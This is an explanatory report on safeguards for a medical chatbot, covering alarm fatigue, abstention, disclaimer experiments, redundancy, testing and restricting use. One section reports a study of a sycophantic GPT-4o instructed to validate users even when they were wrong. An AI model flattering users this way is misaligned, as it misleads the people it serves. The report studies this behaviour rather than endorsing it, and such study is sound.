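People who receive too many false or unimportant alerts may start to ignore all of them, which is known as alarm fatigue. The closest hospital equivalent to the woman's question is the alert a doctor sees when prescribing a risky combination of medicines. Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies of medication alerts, found override rates between 46% and 96%. Doctors seem to override severe warnings too. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at a Belgian hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions.

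A high override rate does not prove that doctors are careless. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against treating overrides as a synonym for fatigue, because the alert may be a duplicate or the doctor may have a good reason to proceed. Two studies that examined samples of overrides reached quite different results:

- *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at drug interaction alerts in US primary care and judged 68% of 496 overrides appropriate.
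- *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* looked at alerts about medicines and kidney function and judged only 29% of 289 overrides appropriate.

So doctors are right to dismiss many alerts, but they also dismiss a substantial number that they should not. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* attributes this partly to habit, as doctors come to override alerts automatically and miss the true ones.

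Some evidence suggests that more alerts lead to more overrides. In the kidney study, doctors who had triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for the others. This could be fatigue, but a doctor with good reason to keep prescribing the same medicine will also trigger and override the same alert repeatedly. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. If that held for a chatbot, users would accept the third warning in a conversation about half as often as the first.

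If users ignored 90% of the warnings on the 1,000 answers, whether right or wrong, they would heed only 4 of the 40 correct ones. Including the 10 errors that the detector missed, 46 of the 50 errors would get through. These override rates come from professionals using hospital software, so they are at best a rough guide to how the public treats warnings from a chatbot.

### Abstention

Kompa and colleagues argue that medical AI should be able to answer "I don't know". A doctor who sees an unusual case asks a colleague for a second opinion, but four of the most widely cited medical models since 2016 had no way to abstain. If a model abstained, staff could order another test or examine the patient more closely. Under this proposal, a system that abstains can still display its prediction, as long as it makes clear that a person needs to look at the case.

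They illustrate the idea with what is in effect an ensemble: 1,000 simple models, trained on resampled patient data, that estimated two patients' risk of heart disease. The average estimates were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation among the models was 7.6 percentage points for the first patient and 15.3 for the second. They would therefore seek more information about the second patient before deciding on treatment.

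The argument relies on the model reporting high uncertainty in the cases it can't handle. Kompa and colleagues expect a well-calibrated model to do this for patients unlike those in its training data. But reasonably calibrated networks often failed to do so in tests by Grefsrud and colleagues, which suggests that this expectation is too optimistic.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" to reduce false alarms. The researchers developed and tested it with data from 515,720 patients in two US health systems. UC San Diego Health later introduced it in two emergency departments, as *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports. Abstention has a different risk here than in a chatbot, because if a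 patient labeled "indeterminate" does have sepsis, the label amounts to a miss unless someone follows it up.

*AI's new prescription* (Shryock, 2026) describes a newer framework proposed by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their system would pause when its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, then request specific tests or suggest a specialist. This would be more useful to a doctor than only withholding a prediction, but it requires estimating how much confidence the evidence supports, which brings back the problem of calibration. In March 2026, the researchers were still building the framework into working systems.

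Zhang and colleagues compared training a language model to abstain with letting it answer and then withholding answers whose confidence score is below a threshold. They tested three open models on three sets of factual questions, with both methods answering the same share of questions. TruthRL, an existing training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a score of zero, had a lower error rate than the threshold method.

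TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving more right answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain. On average, 84.3% of the answers it withheld would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and 59.5% for a threshold on the probability of the answer's wording. When Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold to a separate confidence score, the error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's.

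This is encouraging for a developer without calibration, because semantic entropy needs neither calibrated probabilities nor an answer key. But errors were common in these tests. In one, TruthRL left 27% of the questions unanswered. If it had answered them and been wrong about 84% of the time, it would have been wrong on at least 23% of all questions. With a chatbot that is wrong only 1% of the time, a much larger share of the withheld answers would be right.

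A threshold outside the model is also easier to change. A developer can adjust it in minutes, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when Zhang and colleagues retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining. A developer who starts without calibration will probably need to adjust the threshold often, as pharmacists review the flagged answers and find out how many are wrong.

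## Do users receive warnings and act on them?

A warning prevents harm only if it appears and the user notices it, believes it and acts on it. Each step loses some users. Suppose a detector flags 40 of a chatbot's 50 wrong answers. If 70% of users notice the warning, 60% of those believe that it applies to their answer, and half of those check, then users check

40 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 8.4,

or about 8 of the 50 wrong answers. Some of them will check and still not find the error.

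The percentages are only illustrative, because few studies measure these steps separately. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people use AI advice that may be wrong. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in its main table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So when a warning has no effect in an experiment, it is often unclear which step failed.

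### How often warnings appear

Language models have almost stopped including medical disclaimers in their outputs. Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that the share of outputs with one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. At the 2025 rate, if a chatbot gave 50 wrong medical answers and disclaimers appeared at random, most likely none of the 50 would have one.

These figures cover only the models' outputs, not any notice a company may display elsewhere on the screen. A developer who wants a standing disclaimer should build it into the interface rather than rely on the model to write it.

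Disclaimers may also depend on the question. A 2026 study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* found that models gave more explicit disclaimers for urgent questions. This is sensible because errors about emergencies do more harm, but urgency doesn't indicate how likely an error is. The woman's question about a common painkiller may not look urgent, so the model might answer it wrongly without any disclaimer.

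### Users already expect mistakes

Most people already know that chatbots make mistakes, so a notice saying so would tell them nothing new. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

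Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking AI answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% said they rarely or never did. These self-reports probably overstate how much people check. Some respondents said that checking would defeat the purpose of using AI to save time. Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the answers.

About 11% said they check when an answer looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This catches obvious errors, but a wrong answer about a drug interaction can look just like a right one.

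### Labels that changed opinions of the AI

In the largest of these experiments, a warning changed users' opinions of a chatbot more clearly than it changed the chatbot's influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

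One group saw no label. The others saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation, in one of three versions:

- The basic label stated only that the chatbot was AI and not human.
- The sycophancy label added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The longest label also stated that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The basic label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows the effects of the other two as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

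| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Longest label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| User's belief that she was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

All of these effects are small. A d of −0.18 means that if you randomly picked one user who saw the label and one who did not, the one who saw it would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

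The effects on trust and objectivity were statistically significant, while those on users' belief that they were in the right and their intention to repair the conflict were not. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore conclude that the labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The longest label changed trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 and users' belief that they were in the right by nearly as much, 0.09. The researchers had also decided before the experiment to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the interval excluded improvements of 0.15 or more. For the belief about being right, the intervals for both labels include improvements of almost 0.2, so a meaningful benefit remains possible. The data do rule out a meaningful benefit of the longest label for people's intention to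 repair the conflict.

The experiment therefore shows that any benefit was small. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this may be because the labels did not reduce users' feeling that the chatbot understood and cared for them. If the flattery works through that feeling, knowing about the flattery may not help much.

A pop-up that users had to acknowledge did no better in a different setting, AI writing assistance. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK write a paragraph about a political issue, edit an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion, and choose between the two. In their main study, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and most writers disliked the idea of such a change.

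A follow-up experiment tested pop-up disclaimers with 669 new writers. Some disclaimers warned about effects that writers disliked, such as AI's tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. Others mentioned effects that writers welcomed, such as clearer writing, and some mentioned both kinds. Writers had to acknowledge the pop-up before editing and again before choosing a paragraph. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time. None of the disclaimers changed either figure significantly.

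The writers had to dismiss the pop-up twice, so they almost certainly saw it, though some may not have read it. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people probably do not accept the AI text out of ignorance. The writers may have valued its clarity more than they disliked the distortion.

Changing the model's output worked better than warning about it. In a further study, Röttger and colleagues generated several paragraphs and used the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. This reduced the shift towards extreme positions from 7.4 to 3.4 points, but the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph also fell, from 58.9% to 48.8%.

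Two other experiments, which Blanchard and colleagues describe, concern factual errors and so are closer to the medical chatbot:

- Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomised trial in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they took its advice.
- Spearing and colleagues (2025) warned people in advance that AI was an unreliable source. This reduced their general trust in AI but not the influence of specific false information that an AI had generated.

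People can also doubt an answer and still use it. Blanchard and colleagues cite an analysis of 77 people who worked with a language model while researchers inserted plausible false information into its replies. Those who relied on the model most tended to accept the false information despite hesitating, and they often copied whole paragraphs.

### Warnings that helped people reject wrong answers

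Other experiments found that a general warning can make people more sceptical of false answers without affecting their view of true ones. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT, running the older model GPT-3.5. Six answers were genuine, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. In one answer, "white" became "pale violet hue" in the subtle version and "neon green" in the obvious one.

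Half of the participants saw this notice with every answer: "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." All participants rated the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| Answer | Average rating without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

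The notice raised the share of subtle fabrications that people recognised as inaccurate from 25% to 32%, and the share of obvious ones from 48% to 57%. These effects are also small, since the notice accounts for only about 1% of the variation in ratings of subtle fabrications and about 2% for obvious ones.

The standing disclaimer probably helped by making participants compare each answer more carefully with what they already knew, since it was the same for right and wrong answers and could not show them which to doubt. That helps only people who know something relevant. The woman with the painkiller could read her answer very carefully and still have no way to tell that it was wrong. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that motivation does not help people who lack the knowledge, and that their participants may have been better than the general public at spotting falsehoods.

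The notice also made people click "dislike" on fabricated answers more often, but it did not stop them from clicking "like" or sharing them.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, measured people's decisions rather than their ratings. Participants played the role of doctors and decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease. Each sample mixed dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An AI system gave advice on the first 60 samples, and its errors all went in the same direction. Participants then judged another 25 samples without help, so the researchers could see whether participants had picked up the AI's bias.

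In the first experiment, the researchers divided 175 students into three groups. They told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, told another that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the third no information about its accuracy. The two figures are equivalent, but stressing the risk of error reduced how much students followed wrong advice, and how much bias they later showed on their own, more than stressing accuracy did.

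This framing effect is uncertain. Vicente and Matute mention earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations when they knew its accuracy, but that it made no difference whether the figure described errors or successes.

In a second experiment with 198 people, a more general warning about errors and bias also made participants less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In a third experiment with 243 people, the warning gave some protection, but people who had AI advice still made more errors than a group that worked without AI. When people do well on their own and the AI is biased, as in this case, removing the AI would protect them better than a warning.

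To state an error rate, a developer needs graded answers, but far fewer than a calibration test requires. If a pharmacist checks 200 of the chatbot's answers and finds 40 wrong, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 15% to 26%. This is an average across the chatbot's answers, so the woman can't tell from it how likely the answer she received is to be wrong.

### Less reliance on wrong advice or on all advice

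If a warning makes people reject more wrong answers, it may also make them reject more right ones. To separate these effects, researchers have to measure how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, use the ratio

share of good advice followed / share of bad advice followed.

A ratio of 1 means people follow advice equally often whether it is good or bad. A warning that makes people use advice more selectively raises the ratio.

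Bo and colleagues gave 400 people two kinds of task. One consisted of difficult multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and the other of estimating how many beans were in a jar from photographs. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers deliberately included plenty of bad advice. They compared ordinary advice with three alternatives:

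- A disclaimer, which began: "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem."
- Highlighting of uncertain words. Strong red marked tokens to which the model had given a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those between 37% and 61%.
- An implicit answer, which gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the conclusion.

The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. For the jars, advice counts as good if it would have improved the first estimate, and as followed if the participant moved more than halfway towards it.

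| Version | LSAT: good advice followed | LSAT: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice followed | Jars: bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the LSAT questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, from 1.17 to 1.62. With it, people followed less bad advice and, if anything, slightly more good advice. Highlighting and implicit answers also led people to follow less bad advice, but they seemed to follow less good advice too, though that drop was not statistically significant.

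On the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. The implicit answer made people reject good and bad advice alike, perhaps because many skipped the final calculation.

The LSAT result for the disclaimer is encouraging but not strong. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio twelve times across the two tasks, using three definitions of following advice for the jars task, and only this comparison was significant (p = 0.04). One such result in twelve could easily be due to chance. None of the three versions significantly improved participants' final answers on either task.

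Whether a general drop in reliance is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose the LSAT highlighting figures held for 100 answers that contradict what users first thought.

| Wrong answers among the 100 | Fewer wrong answers followed | Fewer right answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 | 13 |

With a poor system, highlighting would prevent slightly more mistakes than it caused, but with a good one, users would reject about seven right answers for every wrong one they avoided. That might still be acceptable for dangerous drug combinations. Half of the LSAT advice in Bo and colleagues' experiment was wrong, so their results are close to the first row. An experiment like theirs can therefore make caution look more useful than it would be with a better model.

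Telling people to be sceptical can even make their decisions worse. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online classify images with advice from a pretend AI. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out. The advice became much less accurate during one phase. The researchers told some participants to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and gave the others neutral instructions.

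Peters and Scharlau expected the sceptical group to do better, but it tended to do worse. The harm was probably small, since TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, quotes Peters in its summary as saying that the instruction hardly affected how people used the advice. Trust rose after the advice got worse, according to the paper's abstract, but fell according to the summary, so the findings on trust are hard to use.

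More scepticism could do harm. Suppose an AI system is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 65% of the time. If she cannot tell good advice from bad, she gets 65 answers right instead of 80 for every 100 times she ignores the advice. Scepticism would help her only if the system's accuracy fell below 65%, or if she could recognise some of the bad advice.

### Expressions of doubt within the answer

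A developer can also have the chatbot express doubt in its reply, for instance by beginning with "I'm not sure, but". Users are less likely to miss a phrase at the start of the answer than a line at the bottom of the screen. The chatbot can also reserve the phrase for doubtful answers.

*"I'm not sure, but ..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person with impersonal expressions of uncertainty in a medical search engine's answers. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that users became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when a model's wording matched its internal confidence. That finding is more useful to a developer deciding when to add such a phrase.

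That approach needs a measure of internal confidence that at least roughly reflects accuracy, and a developer who cannot establish calibration may not have one. Ranking answers by their risk of error might be enough. If disagreement among several models identifies the riskiest 5% of answers, the chatbot could express doubt in those and answer the rest normally. None of the warning experiments in this section tested a message triggered by disagreement between models.

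Highlighting can fail to help users when the signal behind it is poor, as in Bo and colleagues' study. They highlighted words that the model had been unlikely to choose, but such words are not necessarily part of a wrong answer. They also manipulated some of the advice to recommend wrong answers, so the highlighting may have revealed little about which advice was bad. Participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than ordinary advice, but they did not become significantly better at choosing which advice to follow.

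Highlighting may also have given people false confidence in their own judgement. On the LSAT questions, participants who saw highlighted advice gained more confidence when they were wrong to follow or reject it than when they were right. Among participants who saw the disclaimer, those who followed bad advice gained less confidence than those who followed good advice. Someone who has just become more confident has little reason to check the advice, for example by calling a pharmacist.

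### Why the experiments disagree

The task probably explains more of the conflict between these results than the wording of the warning does. Bo and colleagues used the same disclaimer for two tasks, and it improved the use of advice on only one. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants could check the AI by looking at the colour of the cells, and Nahar and colleagues' obvious fabrications included things that many people would know to be false. In both cases, a warning that made people look more carefully could help them find the error.

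Peters and Scharlau's participants had a harder task. Some people in their pilot tests never worked out the rules for the shapes, and some found the pictures of faces very hard to judge. Sceptical participants could therefore reject good advice as well as bad. The medical students who used ChatGPT were probably in between, since they knew some medicine but were still learning to diagnose.

In the studies of flattery and political writing, users had no factual error to find. A user can't look up whether she was right in a quarrel with a friend, and a paragraph that makes her sound more confident is not wrong in the way that a false claim about a drug interaction is. She may notice the effect and like it. These results are therefore weak evidence that warnings about factual errors fail, although they do show that people can accept an output after a clear warning about it.

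Nahar and colleagues' warning looks successful when judged by how accurate people think an answer is, but not when judged by whether they share it. Participants also had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which few people do when they use a chatbot at home. Being asked for a rating may have encouraged them to think about errors, so the warning might have less effect in ordinary use.

Differences in wording could still matter. Telling users that an AI system is wrong 20% of the time gives them more information than telling them it can make mistakes. But the general warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment also worked, so a warning does not always need a number. None of the experiments here varied the wording, the task and the outcome together, which would be the only way to separate their effects properly.

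These studies were also short, mostly with people seeing the notice for the first time. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed disclaimer to lose some of its effect over time, as hospital alerts do.

### Advice on how to check

Users seem to prefer a notice that gives them something to do. Kelley and colleagues, who work for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, asked respondents to highlight the words they liked or disliked in possible notices for AI products. About four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, compared with about 1.5 for "AI can make mistakes". The researchers conclude that companies should avoid repeating vague warnings and give clear advice on checking. Their claim that people disliked the general warnings is slightly overstated, since more people liked "AI can make mistakes" than disliked it.

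Some respondents wanted to know exactly how to check, how often the AI was wrong, and which topics were more reliable. The notice "Verify the results" includes none of this information. For the woman with the painkiller, a better notice would be "Ask a pharmacist before you take these together", with a telephone number. She could then find the error even if she knew nothing about the medicines.

Blanchard and colleagues reach a similar view from the experimental literature. They find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed, and they see more promise in two alternatives:

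- **Describing where the system fails.** In a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), people who read descriptions of the situations in which an AI system tended to fail became better at detecting its errors and at deciding when to rely on it. This held in three different domains. For a medical chatbot, such a description might state that it often gets interactions with new medicines wrong.
- **Making checks easier.** Another experiment found that people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because they made an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

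A developer can describe where the chatbot fails without a calibrated probability for each answer, but does need to know something about its errors. A pharmacist who grades a few hundred answers might notice that most of the errors concern new medicines. The developer could then show the specific warning only for questions about new medicines. This will not work if the errors show no pattern or if the pharmacist has seen too few of them.

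A company's advertising can also weaken its warnings. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that displays the disclaimer usually promotes the system as well. If it describes the chatbot as reliable or vetted, users may assume that someone has checked the answers.

There is much less evidence on whether advising people to check an answer makes them do it. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer told participants to verify the information, but the experiment asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only reconsider the answer. Kelley and colleagues measured which sentences people liked, not what they did after reading them, and users might prefer "Ask a pharmacist" to "AI can make mistakes" without then asking one.

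## When is the fallback enough, and when should use be restricted?

An error gets past the fallback if the ensemble does not flag it or if the user does not act on the warning. The earlier chatbot gives 50 wrong answers in 1,000, and the detector flags 40 of them. If users correct 60% of the flagged errors, or 24, then 26 wrong answers get through, including the 10 that the detector never flagged.

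In general,

errors that get through = E × (1 − t × u),

where E is the number of wrong answers, t the share of them that the detector flags, and u the share of flagged errors that users correct. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| Change | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| The detector flags 90% of errors instead of 80% | 23 |
| The detector flags every error | 20 |
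| Users correct 80% of flagged errors instead of 60% | 18 |
| Users correct every flagged error | 10 |
| The model makes 25 errors instead of 50 | 13 |

In this example, a clearer warning that raised u to 80% would prevent more harm than a perfect detector. Halving the model's errors would help even more, if users still took the warnings seriously when a larger share were false alarms.

These figures are illustrative, and 60% is probably generous. If users checked only 8 of the 50 errors, as in the earlier example of people who miss, doubt or ignore a warning, about 42 would get through.

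The parts of the chain also affect each other. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold so that the detector flags 90% of wrong answers but also 25% of right ones. False alarms rise from 95 to about 240. If users get tired of them and correct only half of the flagged errors, 27 or 28 errors get through, slightly more than the original 26. False alarms can also cause new mistakes. At the original threshold, if users replaced 10% of the 95 correct replies that were flagged with wrong ones, they would add 9 or 10 errors to the 26.

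The developer has to set a limit on the errors she will accept before she can decide whether the fallback is enough. If the limit is 5 in 1,000 answers, no warning can meet it here, because the detector misses 10 errors. To meet the limit with the same detector and users, the model would have to make fewer than 10 errors in 1,000 answers.

### Redundancy and independent failures

Engineers have long used redundancy, which means installing several components where one would do. If each of two sensors fails on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) explains that this works for hardware because components wear out independently, but that it does not automatically work for software, because copies of a program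 contain the same faults.

In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

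Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from independent failures, given their individual failure rates. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Many of the shared faults came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees. Programs from both universities shared faults, so separating the teams did not prevent them. Language models often learn from similar texts, so developers have even less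 reason to assume that their errors are independent.

#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, who developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to the experiment, as did several of his former students. They said that it was small, its testing was inadequate and a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had produced different results.

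Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the Los Angeles experiments had never tested statistical independence. One had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but it cites important evidence from a NASA-led group, which collected similar data on 20 programs and also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that group and co-authored the 1991 study by Eckhardt and colleagues.

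Redundancy still helped a great deal in the original experiment. The table compares one program with three-program systems that use the majority's output. The middle row is an estimate from the programs' published failure counts.

| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | 700 |
| Three programs, if failures were independent | About 1 |
| Three programs, as measured | 40 |

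Using three programs instead of one reduced failures to about a seventeenth, but a developer who assumed the programs failed independently would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of nearly 40. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for extreme reliability when people's lives are at stake, but they never claimed it was useless. The exact figures come from short programs that students wrote, so they may not apply elsewhere.

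The question matters again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

#### What the system does when versions disagree

Redundancy is safest when the system has a safe response to disagreement. Knight and Leveson describe two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the crew to keep flying and land safely. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals, which turned red if the programs' results differed.

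A chatbot can do something similar by withholding the answer and referring the woman with the painkiller to a pharmacist. This is safe only if she can reach one in time. For someone asking about an overdose in the middle of the night, getting no answer could be dangerous too, so the chatbot should at least give the number of a poison centre or the emergency services.

### Why warnings rank below other safeguards

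Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard. If they can't, they put a guard between the hazard and the person, and they use warnings for the risk that remains. If a workshop machine has an exposed blade, they might first consider replacing the machine, then covering the blade, and only then relying on a sign.

Warnings come last because they depend most on people's behaviour. A machine without a blade cannot cut anyone, and a cover over the blade works as long as it stays in place, but a warning sign works only if each person heeds it every time.

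The developer could remove the hazard by having the chatbot refuse questions about drug combinations. She could guard against it by holding back doubtful answers until a pharmacist has checked them. A notice beside the answer is only a warning. An ensemble can be part of a guard or a warning, depending on whether disagreement among its models blocks the answer or only adds a notice. The Berkeley recommendation of warnings "and/or" ensembles does not make this distinction.

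Removing the hazard also has a drawback, because the woman may turn to a less reliable website instead. But the ranking is still useful because it prompts the developer to ask, before designing a warning, whether the chatbot needs to answer this kind of question at all. Raman and colleagues similarly point out that probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe harms are, takes the underlying hazards as given. They suggest combining it with methods such as "inherent safety", which aims to eliminate hazards.

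### Testing the fallback before relying on it

The developer needs to estimate t and u for her own system, because figures from other systems may not apply. Four kinds of test can provide these estimates.

**Planted errors** show how often the ensemble catches a wrong answer (t). The developer replaces the main model's answers to 100 questions with wrong ones and counts how many the ensemble flags. If it flags 80, the 95% interval for t is about 71% to 87%.

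This test can greatly overstate how well the ensemble catches errors. If the developer invents an absurd dose, nearly every other member will contradict it, but they may not contradict an error that all of them learned from the same source. She should therefore also run the whole ensemble on questions that the chatbot has answered wrongly in the past. Even then, the test covers only errors that somebody has found. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as people who write programs.

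**Random audits of unflagged answers** are the main way to find errors that the detector misses. A pharmacist who reviews only flagged answers never sees these errors, so the developer should also give her a random sample of unflagged answers.

The sample has to be fairly large. If 10 in 865 unflagged answers are wrong, a sample of 50 would contain no errors more than half the time, but a sample of 300 would contain none only about 3% of the time. If the pharmacist finds 3 errors in 300, the 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged answers is about 0.2% to 2.9%, or 2 to 25 missed errors for every 40 caught. The detector could therefore be catching from about 60% to 95% of all errors, so the developer should continue the audits after launch.

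**Tests under expected shifts** show whether the fallback still works when the questions change. The developer can collect questions about medicines approved after the models' training ended, questions with misspelt names, or questions in other languages, and have a pharmacist grade the answers. If the error rate rises from 5% to 20% but the ensemble flags no more answers than before, the fallback fails on these questions. The developer should repeat the tests after every model update.

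The developer needs to observe what real users do after a warning, because asking whether they found it helpful is not enough. In a study with volunteers, she could show some planted errors with a warning and some without, count how many people correct them in each group, and tell everyone the right answers afterwards. The difference between the groups is the effect of the warning. She also needs to follow ordinary users for months, in case the effect wears off, but she should not deliberately show the public dangerous answers to measure it.

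A developer who has an uncertainty score still has to test the rest of the system. The assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues treats uncertainty estimation, intercepting a model's errors and functional safety as separate risk areas.

#### What the tests cannot cover

None of these tests can cover a shift that nobody expects. A pharmacist may also make the same mistake about a medicine as the models and grade the wrong answer as right.

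Very low failure rates are also hard to demonstrate by testing. According to Knight and Leveson, American aviation rules in practice allow critical systems on airliners no more than one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this at the usual 95% confidence level by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for a single system. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, even if the system uses several versions. Assuming that the versions fail independently would make the calculation much easier, but they argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption at such low failure rates.

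For most purposes, a chatbot does not need to meet aviation safety standards. But if one kind of error could kill someone and occurs once in 100,000 answers, an audit of a few hundred answers will almost certainly miss it.

### Restricting use

If tests show that too many errors get through, the developer can check answers against reliable sources, have an expert review them, limit what the chatbot may be used for, or decide not to release it.

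Checking against an up-to-date drug interaction database can catch errors that all the models share, but only if the database covers both medicines and the program identifies them correctly. An expert can answer less standard questions but has limited time.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions are about drug interactions and account for 30 of the 50 errors. The table shows some of the developer's options, assuming the pharmacist makes no mistakes and the detector and users perform as before.

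| Option | Answers the pharmacist checks | Questions refused | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings only | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Pharmacist checks flagged answers before release | 135 | 0 | 10 |
| Refuse interaction questions, warn on the rest | 0 | 200 | About 10 |
| Refuse interaction questions, pharmacist checks other flagged answers | 94 | 200 | 4 |
| Pharmacist checks every answer | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

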